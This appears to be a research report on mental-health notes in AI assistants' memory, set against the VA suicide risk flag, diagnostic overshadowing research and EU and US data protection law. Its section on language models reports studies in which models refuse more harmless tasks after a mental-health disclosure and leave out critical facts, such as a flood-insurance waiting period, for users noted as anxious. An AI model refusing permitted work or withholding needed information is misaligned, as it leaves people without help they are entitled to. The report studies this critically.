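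By day 90, the coordinator has to reassess Owen's suicide risk. She consults his clinicians and goes over the safety plan. He still thinks about suicide most days, so she continues the flag and sets the next review date. At day 180 he is back at work, has not harmed himself again and says the thoughts have mostly gone.

She can now remove the flag, but only with documented evidence that his risk has fallen. A 2020 notice also requires her to consult the clinicians treating him, review his record and make sure he has a completed safety plan. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA-MH HRS Patient Record Flag Install Guide* (2021) describes the form she fills in, which has fields for the coordinator in charge, the next review date and the clinical reasons for removal. Judging by their labels, those reasons include having no suicide plan, no access to lethal means and no recent self-harm.

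Removing a flag stops the alert, but staff can still view the history of inactive flags, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Computerized Patient Record System (CPRS) User Guide* (2021). The coordinator also has to contact Owen every month for a year, much like Motto and Bostrom's caring letters. If he gets worse, she can reactivate the flag. Staff in Marion, Illinois, did so in summer 2023 for a patient who reported suicidal thoughts and later died by suicide, according to *Review of Care Provided to a Patient Who Died by Suicide* (2026), a report by the department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General.

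*Managing Risk and Care* reports a two-year limit for reviewing all flags. For the suicide flag, this is probably only an outer limit, because the 90-day rule seems to remain in place. The VA revised its form after publishing the 2023 directive, but its *VA-MH HRS Patient Record Flag Template Update Install Guide* (2024) lists no change to that rule.

### Suicide after activation and after removal

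In the largest study of the flag, *Suicide Mortality Among Veterans Health Administration Care Recipients*, VA researchers followed 47,015 veterans who received a new flag between 2014 and 2016, and 41,251 whose flags were then removed. The first-month and whole-year rates in the table come from the study, and the others are calculated from its cumulative counts and rates.

| Suicides per 100,000 person-years | After activation | After removal |
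|---|---|---|
| First month | 2,058 | 600 |
| Second month | about 960 | about 500 |
| Months 3–6 | about 530 | about 410 |
| Months 7–9 | about 570 | about 290 |
| Months 10–12 | about 430 | about 420 |
| Whole year | 682 | 408 |

Coordinators were clearly flagging people at high risk. Within a year of their flag's activation, 316 of them had died by suicide, about one in 150, which is 21 times the risk of VA patients without a flag. The danger was greatest early on, as it is after a hospital stay, and 38% of the year's suicides came in the first two months. A review at day 90 is too late to help many of those who die, so that help has to come from the visits in the first weeks.

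Suicide risk was also high in the year after a flag was removed, at about 12 times that of unflagged patients. The researchers suggest that some veterans have a lasting risk, that staff removed some flags too early, or both. Losing the extra attention might also have contributed, and the study can't separate these explanations. The researchers point out that keeping flags on longer could cause alert fatigue, in which people see so many warnings that they stop reacting. WorldVistA's *Patient Record Flags Overview*, documentation for the VA's record software, also warns that users may ignore flags if sites overuse them.

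Nobody knows whether the flag itself saves lives. This study compared flagged patients with VA patients in general, but answering that question would require comparing them with patients at equal risk who had no flag. The data also predate the 2020 rules on removing flags.

Despite the 90-day rule, many flags had no timely review on record. In the first 100 days, staff continued 53.6% of flags and removed 4.2%, and 1% of the veterans died of any cause before a review. For the remaining 41.3%, the researchers found no further action, so those reviews were late, missing or done without an entry.

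When staff did act, they kept the flag about 93% of the time. Most of these patients may well have needed it, since the average flag lasted 185 days. But a coordinator also has a personal reason to renew. If she removes a flag and the patient dies, investigators will examine her decision, while a flag that stays on three months too long will probably go unnoticed.

### What inspectors found

In a San Diego case, the coordinator removed a patient's suicide risk flag without contacting the patient or consulting the treatment team, and the patient later died by suicide. VA OIG's *Alleged Deficiencies in Mental Health Care Prior to a Death by Suicide* found that the hospital had assessed the patient's suicide risk adequately and had not denied care, but recommended that the VA's head of health care improve how staff manage these flags. VA OIG closed that recommendation in July 2020, the year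 the VA formalized the removal process. VA OIG also examined whether staff had properly evaluated another patient, who was in their 20s, during a flag review. That patient died by suicide in fall 2019.

Inspectors review single cases because something went wrong, so national reviews are a better guide to ordinary practice. VA OIG's *Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Programs in Veterans Health Administration Facilities* checked the rules on flags, 90-day reviews and follow-up. Becker's Hospital Review's *45% of VA clinicians don’t complete suicide-prevention training* gives figures from what appears to be the same review. Clinicians had not placed a flag for 13.6% of high-risk inpatients, and 15.3% of high-risk patients did not get the four required evaluations in the 30 days after leaving hospital.

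A later inspection of patients who left VA mental health units between October 2019 and September 2020 found much worse follow-up. MDedge reports that 48% of flagged patients had all four visits, 34% had between one and three, and 18% had none. The samples differ, and the later one was small, so the gap doesn't prove a decline. VA OIG's national review for fiscal year 2020 also found weak follow-up, both for the four visits and for flagged patients who missed appointments, though hospitals generally did well at tracking high-risk veterans and writing safety plans on time.

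The VA told Military.com that it had roughly 20,000 active flags of all types in November 2025 and no central data on how often staff remove them. Researchers had already counted 41,251 removals of the suicide flag over three years, so the records contain this information, but the department apparently does not compile it routinely.

### Markers that staff rarely review

The VA uses the same software to flag disruptive or threatening behavior, but a copy of the software settings published by WorldVistA gives these flags a review interval of 730 days, about eight times as long as for the suicide flag. In a sample of 30 facilities, staff took a median of 30 days to assign a flag, and in one case 469 days, according to VA OIG's *Management of Disruptive Patient Behavior at VA Medical Facilities* (2013). A veteran who shouted at a receptionist could therefore go a year without another incident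 before the flag appeared, and two more years before anyone had to review it.

Patients often didn't know about these flags. VA policy required staff to tell them and to explain that they could ask for a change or appeal. In VA OIG's *Management of Disruptive and Violent Behavior in Veterans Health Administration Facilities* (2018), inspectors who visited 29 facilities found that staff were not following this policy. The VA then decided to narrow the policy, saying that telling patients could put clinicians at risk. The OIG agreed that staff need only notify patients whose care the hospital had formally restricted, but then found that staff often failed to notify those patients too. A committee at each hospital oversees the flags, but at 39% of facilities the patient advocate attended fewer than half of its meetings.

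One national flag, which instructs staff to address a patient as female, has no review date, and the Department of Veterans Affairs built the software so that nobody can deactivate the flag. A permanent flag makes sense for a fact that is unlikely to change, but suicidal thoughts can change within hours.

Diagnoses go on the problem list, a running list of the patient's conditions near the front of most electronic records. An entry typically stays until a clinician marks it as resolved, and no coordinator is assigned to check it. Owen could lose his suicide flag after six months and still have "major depressive disorder" on his problem list twenty years later, where each new doctor would read it. An assistant's ordinary memory notes are much more like the problem list than the suicide flag.

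### What an assistant's memory has and lacks

The suicide flag relies on several working parts, some of which the VA itself has only partly built.

| Working part | VA suicide flag | Ordinary memory note | ChatGPT safety summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Suicide prevention coordinator | The user, in effect | None announced |
| Stated grounds | An attempt, serious thoughts or warning signs | Often lost when the model rewords a remark | A short factual note |
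| End date | Review every 90 days, but no automatic end | None | Limited, with the length unpublished |
| Fresh evidence | Reassessment by a clinician | Not required | Not published |
| Notice | Contact expected before removal | Depends on the product | None documented |
| Route to object | Request to change or remove the flag | Edit or delete the note | None documented |

A named owner would be the hardest part to copy because of the number of users involved. The VA set about 300 new suicide flags a week during the study. Roughly 1.5 million ChatGPT users a week may show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending ten minutes on each would take reviewers 250,000 hours a week, the work of more than 6,000 full-time staff, before counting false alarms or second reviews. Reviewers would also have only the text of a chat, while Owen's coordinator can phone him and ask his psychiatrist.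 A company could reserve human owners for the few most serious notes, but software would have to manage the rest.

Recording the grounds for a conclusion is much easier. The software could store the model's conclusion with the date and the user's own sentence, or a pointer to the message. A later model could then check whether "suicidal" came from a plan or from a remark about not wanting to wake up. The main obstacle is again privacy, because an exact quotation reveals more than a vague summary.

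The VA's 90-day date is a deadline for staff, and the flag stays on if they miss it. This is a reasonable default if a coordinator is supposed to notice, but a note in an AI assistant's memory has no coordinator, so a missed review would leave it in force indefinitely. The VA's 2010 directive on flags had the same problem. It formally expired at the end of 2015, but staff had to keep following it until a replacement came out in November 2023, according to the Veterans Health Administration's list of *Directives*. Software can delete a note on a set date without anyone remembering to do it, but a user who is still in danger would then lose the protection on the same schedule as one who has recovered.

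An assistant could reduce that drawback by letting a note lapse unless the user gives a new sign of risk. This would reverse the VA's rule, which since 2020 has required evidence to remove a flag. VA staff can get that evidence by seeing the patient, but an assistant depends on users to report that they feel better. Users seldom do, so most of an assistant's notes would never expire under the VA's rule.

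The new sign would have to come from the user. A model that has read "user expressed a wish to die" may interpret "I'm exhausted" as confirmation and renew the note largely because of the note itself. A developer could prevent some of this by using a separate model that has not seen the old note to judge the new message. But that model might miss a remark that is alarming only in light of the earlier one, so the developer would have to test which error is more common.

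The VA offers the least guidance on notifying patients. The San Diego inspectors criticized a coordinator for removing a flag without contacting the patient, but the 2018 inspection of behavior flags showed how easily staff skip notification when it is awkward. An app can send a notice every time, as Claude does when it saves a sensitive topic, and it could wait until the next day so the notice doesn't arrive during a crisis.

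Veterans who object to a flag can ask the VA to change or remove it, and a staff member decides. OpenAI's staff could review corrections to safety summaries in the same way. This works only if someone reads the requests, but there would probably be far fewer requests than summaries, since most users would never object. Users would also need to be able to find out that a summary exists before they could object to it.

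## What happens when a psychiatric label stays on the record

A doctor who sees "major depressive disorder" on a patient's problem list may attribute new tiredness to depression and never test for anemia. This is an example of diagnostic overshadowing, in which a clinician attributes a new symptom to a diagnosis already on the record and misses its real cause.

### How a label hides a symptom

The term "diagnostic overshadowing" comes from work on intellectual disability. Reiss, Levitan and Szyszko (1982), in *Emotional Disturbance and Mental Retardation*, gave psychologists a description of a person with a debilitating fear. The psychologists were less likely to diagnose an emotional disorder when the person was described as having an intellectual disability than when the person was described as having average intelligence. White (1995), in *Diagnostic Overshadowing and Mental-Retardation*,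 combined similar experiments in a meta-analysis.

Jones, Howard and Thornicroft's editorial *Diagnostic Overshadowing* (2008) used the term for a different mistake, in which clinicians miss a physical illness because of the patient's psychiatric label. Hallyburton's *Diagnostic overshadowing* (2022) reviewed 25 publications and settled on a broader definition that covers any existing diagnosis.

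Suppose a man with schizophrenia comes to an emergency department with stomach pain. The nurse reads the diagnosis before she examines him and describes his complaint as vague. The doctor can now explain the pain by the diagnosis, so he orders fewer tests and finds nothing. He records the pain as part of the psychiatric illness, which makes the next doctor even less likely to investigate.

For *Diagnostic Overshadowing and Other Challenges Involved in the Diagnostic Process* (2014), Shefer, Henderson and colleagues interviewed 18 doctors and 21 nurses from emergency departments and psychiatric liaison teams in four British hospitals. The clinicians described cases in which a patient's mental illness had led to a wrong diagnosis or delayed treatment. *Barking dogs seldom bite?* (Gonçalves Cerejeira, Burón and colleagues, 2021) reports the case of a 57-year-old man who arrived confused and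 disoriented. His record included factitious disorder, a condition in which people feign or produce symptoms, and staff misdiagnosed him.

Prejudice is only one of the causes. The doctors in *General practitioners’ experiences of providing somatic care* blamed short appointments, which leave little time to work out whether a symptom comes from a physical disease, a medicine or the mental illness. Some also had to spend time persuading hospital specialists that a referral was for a physical problem.

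The label can also matter outside medicine. In *Although I'm mentally ill*, a study of patients' experiences, a participant diagnosed with borderline personality disorder and cannabis abuse noticed that people at the youth welfare office and the court changed as soon as they learned of the diagnoses.

### How much care patients lose

Interviews and case reports can't show how often overshadowing happens. Druss, Bradford and colleagues (2000), in *Mental Disorders and Use of Cardiovascular Procedures After Myocardial Infarction*, studied the records of 113,653 Americans aged 65 or older who were hospitalized for a heart attack. Doctors reopened blocked arteries with a balloon in 16.8% of patients without a mental disorder and 11.8% of those with one. The rates for bypass surgery were 12.6% and 8.2%.

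Most of the gap arose before treatment. After adjustment for other differences, patients with a mental disorder were 41% to 78% as likely as other patients to have cardiac catheterization, the test that shows which arteries are blocked. Among patients who had the test, those with and without a mental disorder received treatment at similar rates. Overshadowing would produce this pattern, but the study can't prove that the label caused it, because some patients may have declined the test or been too ill for it.

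In *Effect of a Patient's Psychiatric History on Physicians' Estimation of Probability of Disease*, Graber, Bergus and colleagues (2000) asked family doctors about an invented patient with a severe headache or abdominal pain, changing only the patient's psychiatric history. Doctors who read that the patient had a history of depression thought a serious illness less likely and were less willing to order tests. Doctors may act differently with a real patient than on a questionnaire, but together the two studies make a fairly strong case that the label itself reduces testing.

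### The wording of the record

Two records can contain the same diagnosis and still lead to different care. In *Do Words Matter?*, Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues (2018) wrote two chart notes with the same medical facts about a 28-year-old man in an emergency department with severe pain from sickle cell disease. In one, he had spent the previous afternoon with friends and wasn't tolerating his oxygen mask. In the other, he had spent it "hanging out" with them outside a McDonald's and refused the mask.

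The researchers randomly assigned 413 medical students and residents (doctors in training) to read either the stigmatizing or the neutral note. Those who read the stigmatizing note had more negative attitudes toward the patient, scoring 20.6 against 25.6 for the neutral note on a scale from 7 to 35. Residents who read it also chose less aggressive pain treatment, scoring 5.56 against 6.22 on a scale from 2 to 7. The difference in treatment is modest, but it came from wording alone, and a chart note can influence every clinician who later reads it.

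Sickle cell disease is not a psychiatric diagnosis, so the experiment shows the effect of a hostile description more than that of a label. *Does It Matter How We Refer to Individuals With Substance-Related Conditions?* (Kelly and Westerhoff, 2010) comes closer to testing a label. In that study, 516 mental health clinicians read about a man described as either "a substance abuser" or having "a substance use disorder". Those who read "substance abuser" were more inclined to blame him personally and to favor punitive measures.

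An assistant's memory notes raise the same problem, because the model usually paraphrases what the user wrote. "User claims to have chest pain during panic attacks" and "user has chest pain during panic attacks" could both come from the same remark, but the first invites doubt.

### Rosenhan's hospital patients

The most famous evidence about psychiatric labels is also among the least reliable. In *On Being Sane in Insane Places*, the psychologist David Rosenhan (1973) reported that eight healthy people were admitted to all 12 American hospitals they went to after complaining of voices that said "empty", "hollow" and "thud". They then behaved normally, but stayed for an average of 19 days, and nearly all left with a diagnosis of schizophrenia "in remission". Rosenhan argued that the label made staff reinterpret ordinary behavior. For example, a nurse who saw one of them taking notes recorded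 it as "writing behavior".

Psychiatrists objected early on that the admissions proved little. Seymour Kety pointed out that doctors would also misdiagnose a person who secretly drank a quart of blood and then vomited it in an emergency room, and that this mistake would not discredit them. Robert Spitzer argued that hospitals rarely discharged anyone as "in remission", so discharging these patients that way showed that the staff had noticed they were well.

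Journalist Susannah Cahalan's book *The Great Pretender* (2019) raised doubts about Rosenhan's data. According to the medical record she found of his own stay, he had told the doctors much more than he reported in the published article, including that he had thought about suicide. Admitting him was therefore far more reasonable than the article implies. She could trace only two other participants. One, Harry Lando, had found his hospital helpful, and Rosenhan had left him out of the results. She could not confirm that the remaining six existed.

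Langer and Abelson's *A Patient by Any Other Name* (1974) offers better evidence for Rosenhan's main idea. The researchers showed therapists a recorded interview with a man and described him as either a job applicant or a patient. Therapists with psychoanalytic training considered him more disturbed if they believed he was a patient, while behavior therapists rated him about the same either way. A label can therefore change a clinician's judgment, but training can limit its effect.

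### What a known diagnosis is good for

A missing psychiatric diagnosis can harm patients too. In *Panic Disorder in Emergency Department Chest Pain Patients* (1996), Fleet, Dupuis and colleagues assessed 441 people who came to a Montreal heart hospital with chest pain. About a quarter had panic disorder, which causes recurrent sudden attacks of intense fear, and the cardiologists had missed it in 98% of them. *Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) notes that such patients may leave without an explanation for their symptoms or a route into mental health care, and then come back repeatedly.

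A doctor can also learn from a psychiatric history which medicines the patient may be taking. Benzodiazepines, which doctors sometimes prescribe for panic, can fatally slow breathing when taken with alcohol or other sedatives. Some patients hide their history to avoid prejudice, which may also keep the doctor from learning of that danger.

Memory can also help when the person who needs advice has no regular doctor. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a study by Zaman and Hoque, who found that a chatbot's accumulated memory gave it context for useful health advice, particularly for women in places with struggling public health systems and long waits.

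### Language models given the same label

Few researchers have tested how a stored mental health note changes a language model's answers. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, made the most direct comparison, but used agent tasks rather than health questions. Yildirim gave eight models the same 176 tasks under three conditions. The first contained only the request, and the second put a short biography before it, describing a project coordinator who reads, watches films and sometimes travels. The third added one sentence to the biography, "I have a mental health condition."

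| Harmless tasks refused | No biography | Biography | Biography and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

For Opus 4.5, the ordinary biography raised the refusal rate by about ten percentage points, and the disclosure raised it by another eight. On its own, the second increase was statistically significant (p = 0.013). But testing eight models makes a chance result more likely, and after Yildirim corrected for this, the disclosure had no significant effect on refusals of harmless tasks in any model. The models may therefore be reacting largely to the presence of personal information.

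The mental health disclosure may still matter, since sentences about a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect in a smaller follow-up with three models. Yildirim suggests that a model may treat the mental health sentence as a sign of vulnerability and become more cautious, which the developer would see as protection and the user as a refusal. The refusal rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday requests, because the test tasks were harmless versions of malicious ones.

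A user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing, but a user who gets an incomplete answer may not. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested whether a memory note makes a model leave out information. Five models each answered 100 everyday questions, such as where to put a generator, for which Cahyono had a list of critical facts. One version of the note described the user as anxious and overwhelmed by detailed health or money information, and not good with numbers. These are traits rather than a diagnosis, and the note contained no request for shorter answers.

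All five models missed critical facts more often with this note than without it. Some of the increase came from the extra text, so a memory containing three irrelevant lines is a fairer comparison. DeepSeek V4 Pro missed a critical fact in 18% of answers with the anxious note and 6% with the irrelevant lines. The rates were 38% and 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 12% and 5% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The differences in the other two models could have been chance.

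DeepSeek's reasoning traces give direct evidence of the cause. In 78% of them, it decided to leave out specific information because of the user, compared with 1% when the memory held only neutral facts. In one case, the user was buying a house near a river. DeepSeek planned to "avoid numbers" and omitted that flood insurance usually takes effect only after 30 days. A considerate person might do the same for an anxious friend, but the friend could be left without coverage during the wait.

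AI models wrote and checked the questions behind these results, and the only human reviewer, Cahyono, is not an expert in their subjects. When another model played the user and made a plan from each answer, the note about anxiety combined with a stored preference for short answers raised the share of harmful or uninformed plans only from 20% to 23%. That model may have already known the facts missing from the answers, which a real user might not.

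Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, found something close to the opposite of overshadowing. They asked models to rate the urgency of 352 children's emergency visits on a five-level scale, then added one line of background and asked again. When the line mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis and an earlier psychiatric hospital stay, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, rated 14.2% of the cases as more urgent and 1.7% as less urgent, despite instructions to ignore psychiatric history.

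Stating that the child had no psychiatric history also changed the ratings, lowering the urgency of 10.2% of cases. A version of the model that the researchers trained further on triage changed its ratings less, but it still rated 3.4% of cases as less urgent after reading the psychiatric history. Aljohani and colleagues compared each rating with the model's own earlier one, so their results show that the label had an effect but not which rating was right.

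Other work is less specific to stored psychiatric labels. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) test how flawed memory misleads a model in seven areas, including mental health, but they seeded that memory with misleading entries. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) reports total refusals in 64.3% of the replies to its queries about eating disorders. Those queries contained the sensitive subject, so the figure can't show how a stored label would affect the reply to an unrelated question.

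These tests suggest that a mental health note can make a model refuse more often, leave out more information, or judge a patient to be in greater danger, depending on the model and the task. No published test seems to have compared a current chat assistant's answers to the same medical question with and without a stored psychiatric diagnosis.

### Chest pain and a note about panic attacks

Dana is a hypothetical 54-year-old whose assistant saved the note "User has panic attacks" to memory a year ago. One evening she writes, "My heart is racing and my chest feels tight. How do I make it stop?"

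Without the note, a good assistant would first ask about warning signs, such as pain spreading to the arm or jaw, sweating or trouble breathing, and tell her to call emergency services if she has any. With the note, it might go straight to a breathing exercise, which would be overshadowing and could delay an ambulance. Or it might give her a crisis line number, which would address the psychiatric label but not her chest symptoms.

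The note is evidence about the cause, so it should change the assistant's estimate, but by less than it might seem to. Suppose that, of 1,000 people without the note who send this message, 30 have a heart problem that needs urgent care. Suppose also that people with the note send it because of panic five times as often as people without it, and for every other reason equally often.

| Cause of the message | People without the note | People with the note |
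|---|---|---|
| Urgent heart problem | 30 | 30 |
| Panic attack | 200 | 1,000 |
| Anything else | 770 | 770 |
| Share with an urgent heart problem | 3.0% | 1.7% |

The numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds for any similar set. Panic attacks do not protect the heart, so they lower the share of dangerous messages only by adding messages with a harmless cause. Of the panic patients that Fleet and colleagues identified, 44% also had known coronary artery disease, although the study took place at a heart hospital, which will see more such patients than an assistant does.

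So Dana needs the same safety questions as anyone else, and the note becomes useful once she has answered them. The assistant could ask whether this feels like her earlier attacks and whether a doctor has checked her heart since they began. If nothing suggests an emergency, it could help her through the attack in a way that suits someone who has had them before.

One of Cahyono's experiments suggests how to build this. The model first listed the points the user had to know, without seeing the notes about her personality and preferences. It then wrote a reply that had to include those points. In a test with a stronger set of cues, including a request to keep the answer simple, this method cut DeepSeek's rate of missing critical facts from 47% to 19%.

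Hiding every note from the first step would be a mistake, though, because Ines's question about a medicine is dangerous only in light of her earlier disclosure. A developer could instead give the first step the notes that are reasons for more caution and withhold those that offer innocent explanations. Some notes do both, such as "User has panic attacks," which is an innocent explanation for a racing heart but a reason for caution if Dana asks about mixing her tablets with wine.

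Asking about warning signs every time also has a downside for someone who panics often. *Position* (2025), a paper on overcautious health answers, cites research in which people with high health anxiety felt worse after checking symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved. In Pan and colleagues' study, one of the researchers examined three years of his own ChatGPT use for panic disorder. During one episode he took his blood pressure more than 30 times in half an hour and kept reporting the readings to ChatGPT until it told him to stop checking.

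*HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a set of mental health questions from HealthBench, includes a message much like Dana's. The user has had anxiety for two years, feels that their chest is "going to explode", distrusts doctors after a misdiagnosis and wants something from the pharmacy. Claude Opus 5's reply scored −0.172. One score is weak evidence about a model, but this question combines the two dangers Dana's assistant has to manage, because the user blames anxiety and has already been misdiagnosed once.

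## Data protection limits on keeping inferred mental-health information

The Department of Veterans Affairs can flag Owen's record because its hospitals treat him. A company that runs a chat assistant usually doesn't treat its users, so it needs another legal reason to keep a note about a user's mental health. Suppose Ines lives in Lisbon, and her assistant saved the note "user may be suicidal" on that Sunday night. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the note, even though no doctor wrote it and Ines never used those words.

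### Whether a guess counts as health data

Article 4(15) of the GDPR defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status. Health data belong to the "special categories", along with data about religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits companies from processing such data, which includes storing them, unless one of ten exceptions applies.

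The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of the GDPR binds national courts, has left the company little room to argue that the note is only a program's guess. Its 2022 ruling in case C-184/20 concerned officials in Lithuania whose declarations of interests were published online with their partners' names, from which a reader could deduce an official's sexual orientation. According to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, the Court held that Article 9 covers any data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information concerning a natural person".

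Case C-252/21, decided in 2023, concerned the data Facebook gathers about its users' visits to other sites and apps. Article 9 applies if the processing can reveal sensitive information about the user or anyone else, according to the text of the ruling in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, published by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). The Court added that this holds even if the information is wrong or the company was not trying to obtain it.

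In a case about an online pharmacy, CJEU (2024) ruled that an order for a non-prescription medicine is health data, even though the pharmacy knows only "with a certain degree of probability" that the customer will take it. An advocate general, who advises the Court, had proposed a narrower test that depended on context, according to Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision*.

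If buying a packet of tablets reveals health data, the note "user may be suicidal" certainly does, despite the word "may". A note that wrongly describes a novelist as possibly suicidal is also health data, as is a note that a user's son may be suicidal, even if the son has never used the app.

It is less clear how far the rule applies. Ines's one-line question on Monday links her to a medicine much as an order would, so under the pharmacy ruling it may be health data on its own. But none of these cases involved a chat assistant, and on that reading, processing almost any question about a headache would require an Article 9 exception.

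### Grounds for keeping the note

A company needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9, as Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* explains. Its legitimate interest in keeping users safe could satisfy Article 6, but legitimate interest is not an exception under Article 9.

| Article 9 exception | Could it cover the note? | Settled or argued? |
|---|---|---|
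| Explicit consent | Yes, if Ines agreed to this specific use | Settled in principle; each consent can still be challenged |
| Vital interests | Only while she is physically or legally unable to consent | Settled by the wording |
| Health care | Only under a professional with a duty of secrecy | Settled by the wording |
| Substantial public interest | Only if EU or national law provides for it | Argued |
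| Legal claims | Perhaps a sealed copy, but not a note that shapes replies | Argued |

Consent is the most obvious legal basis, but she would have to agree explicitly to the assistant keeping a record; telling it about her despair is not enough. Consent given at one in the morning, minutes after she wrote that she would rather not wake up, would be easy to challenge later. It would be much stronger if she gave it on a calm day, in a setting that described the note and its purpose. She could withdraw it at any time. OpenAI's safety summaries can apply even when a user has switched memory off, so consent is a poor basis for them.

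The vital interests exception applies only when the person can't consent. If Ines wrote that she had taken an overdose and then stopped replying, the company could very plausibly rely on it to pass her details to an ambulance service. On Monday morning she is awake and typing, so the company could ask for her consent. On a strict reading, the exception therefore covers the emergency but not the days after it.

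British law, which kept most of the GDPR after Brexit, comes closer to allowing a safety note. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets an organization process health data without consent to protect a person at risk from harm, if asking for consent would be unreasonable or defeat the purpose. An adult counts as at risk only if she has needs for care and support that leave her unable to protect herself, so it is doubtful that Ines would qualify. The GDPR lets EU countries pass similar laws, but a company cannot create the exception for itself.

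The problem arises before anyone saves a note, because a classifier that labels a message as suicidal is already processing health data. When Facebook began scanning posts worldwide for signs of suicide risk in 2017, it left out the EU, which many observers attributed to privacy law. It introduced a more limited version there in 2020. Few regulators would want the strictest reading of Article 9 of the GDPR to prevent an assistant from showing a crisis banner. But a company can more easily defend a label that prompts a helpline referral and is then deleted than one that it stores.

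### Purpose, accuracy and time

Even with a valid ground for keeping the note, Article 5 restricts what the company does with it. Under the purpose limitation principle, the company cannot collect data for one purpose and then use them for an incompatible one. A note saved to protect Ines from a dangerous answer should not influence her cover letter in week ten, let alone the advertisements she sees.

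A related principle, data minimization, limits companies to the data they need. In October 2024, after an advisory opinion by Rantos (2024) in *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, a case about Facebook's advertising, the Court ruled that a social network can't use all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. Safety is a better reason to keep data than advertising, but a company would still struggle to justify keeping a note about every bad night indefinitely.

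The accuracy principle is hard to apply to a note that Ines "may be suicidal", because nothing she does can prove it false. In a 2017 case about an exam candidate, the EU Court of Justice held that the accuracy of data depends on the purpose for which it was collected. If the purpose is to protect Ines now, an undated note becomes inaccurate as the weeks pass, so the principle favors a dated record of her own words.

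If Ines disputes the note, Article 18 gives her the right to have its use restricted while the company checks it. The company may keep storing the note but can use it only with her consent or for a few other reasons, such as legal claims or protecting someone else's rights. Her own safety is not one of the listed reasons, although a company might argue that it falls under "important public interest".

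The GDPR sets no fixed storage period. A company may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and under Article 13 it must tell people the period or the criteria for deciding it. OpenAI's statement that it keeps safety summaries for a "limited time" seems too vague to satisfy Article 13, because European regulators' guidance on transparency rejects similarly general statements.

Ines's way of ending the note depends on the ground the company chose:

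- If it relied on consent, she can withdraw it, and Article 17 then requires erasure unless another ground applies.
- If it relied on legitimate interests for the Article 6 half, she can object under Article 21, and the company must stop unless it shows compelling reasons that override hers.
- If it relied on vital interests, she has no right to object, but she can demand erasure once the emergency has passed.

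The company has up to a month to respond to an erasure request, and longer in complex cases. A note that expires after two weeks might be gone before that deadline, so a short expiry protects the user better than the right to erasure does.

### What the EU's proposals would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. An internal draft that leaked beforehand would have limited Article 9 to data that "directly" reveal someone's health status, according to *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025), from the Austrian privacy group noyb. That wording would probably still have covered "user may be suicidal", which is explicitly about her health, but it would have excluded much of the information behind the note, such as a question about a medicine. No such change appears in summaries of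 the position that EU governments adopted in October 2026.

The Commission proposed a new exception for sensitive data that end up in AI systems incidentally. Under the conditions quoted in Council of European Dentists (2026), a company would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any it identified. If removal took disproportionate effort, it would have to keep the data from being used to produce outputs. With a safety note, the company does the opposite, identifying sensitive data in order to use them in a reply.

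The exception would not cover the note in any case. In a joint opinion (EDPB and EDPS (2026)), the EU's data protection authorities welcomed an exception for "incidental and residual" processing but considered it inapplicable where sensitive data are central to the system's work, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of May 2026, goes further and excludes sensitive data collected through users' prompts. For such data, the company would have to rely on consent or another existing exception.

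The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that another provision would treat the use of personal data for AI as generally resting on a legitimate interest. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, called the change a "digital expropriation". The provision would settle only whether the note has a lawful basis under Article 6, which was the easier half of the question.

The proposals could have more effect on whether a user can find out that a note exists. A user who can't see a safety summary on any settings page can still send an access request, which obliges the company to disclose the personal data it holds about her. Companies could gain broader grounds for refusing requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as collecting evidence for a dispute, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. That could affect a user who wants to see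 what an assistant recorded about her before she sues. The governments' version is narrower and concerns requests made with "an abusive intention", according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026).

None of this is law yet. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the governments agreed on their position on October 21, 2026, but negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own.

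### The same note in the United States

If Ines lived in Seattle, the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, usually wouldn't protect what she wrote. HIPAA applies to health insurers, most health care providers, data clearinghouses and the contractors who handle patient records for them. It doesn't cover a general chatbot unless a hospital or another covered organization provides it under contract. The same sentence can therefore be protected health information in a clinic's app and ordinary customer data in ChatGPT.

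Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023 partly to fill this gap. The act covers information that identifies a consumer's past, present or future mental health status, and expressly includes information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information" by means such as algorithms or machine learning. It almost certainly covers both the note about Ines and a guess about her mental health based on her sleeping hours or her taste in films.

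A company may collect such data only with consent or as far as necessary to provide a product or service the consumer requested. Ines asked for a conversation about losing her job. A company could argue that keeping that conversation safe requires remembering some signs of danger, while she could answer that she never asked for a record. The first lawsuit under the law, filed against Amazon in 2025, concerned location data, so it offers little guidance here.

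When Ines asks, the company has to delete the data from all its systems, though it can take up to six months to delete it from backups. The law has exceptions for matters such as security incidents, fraud and illegal activity, but no general exception for preventing suicide. Consumers can sue over violations.

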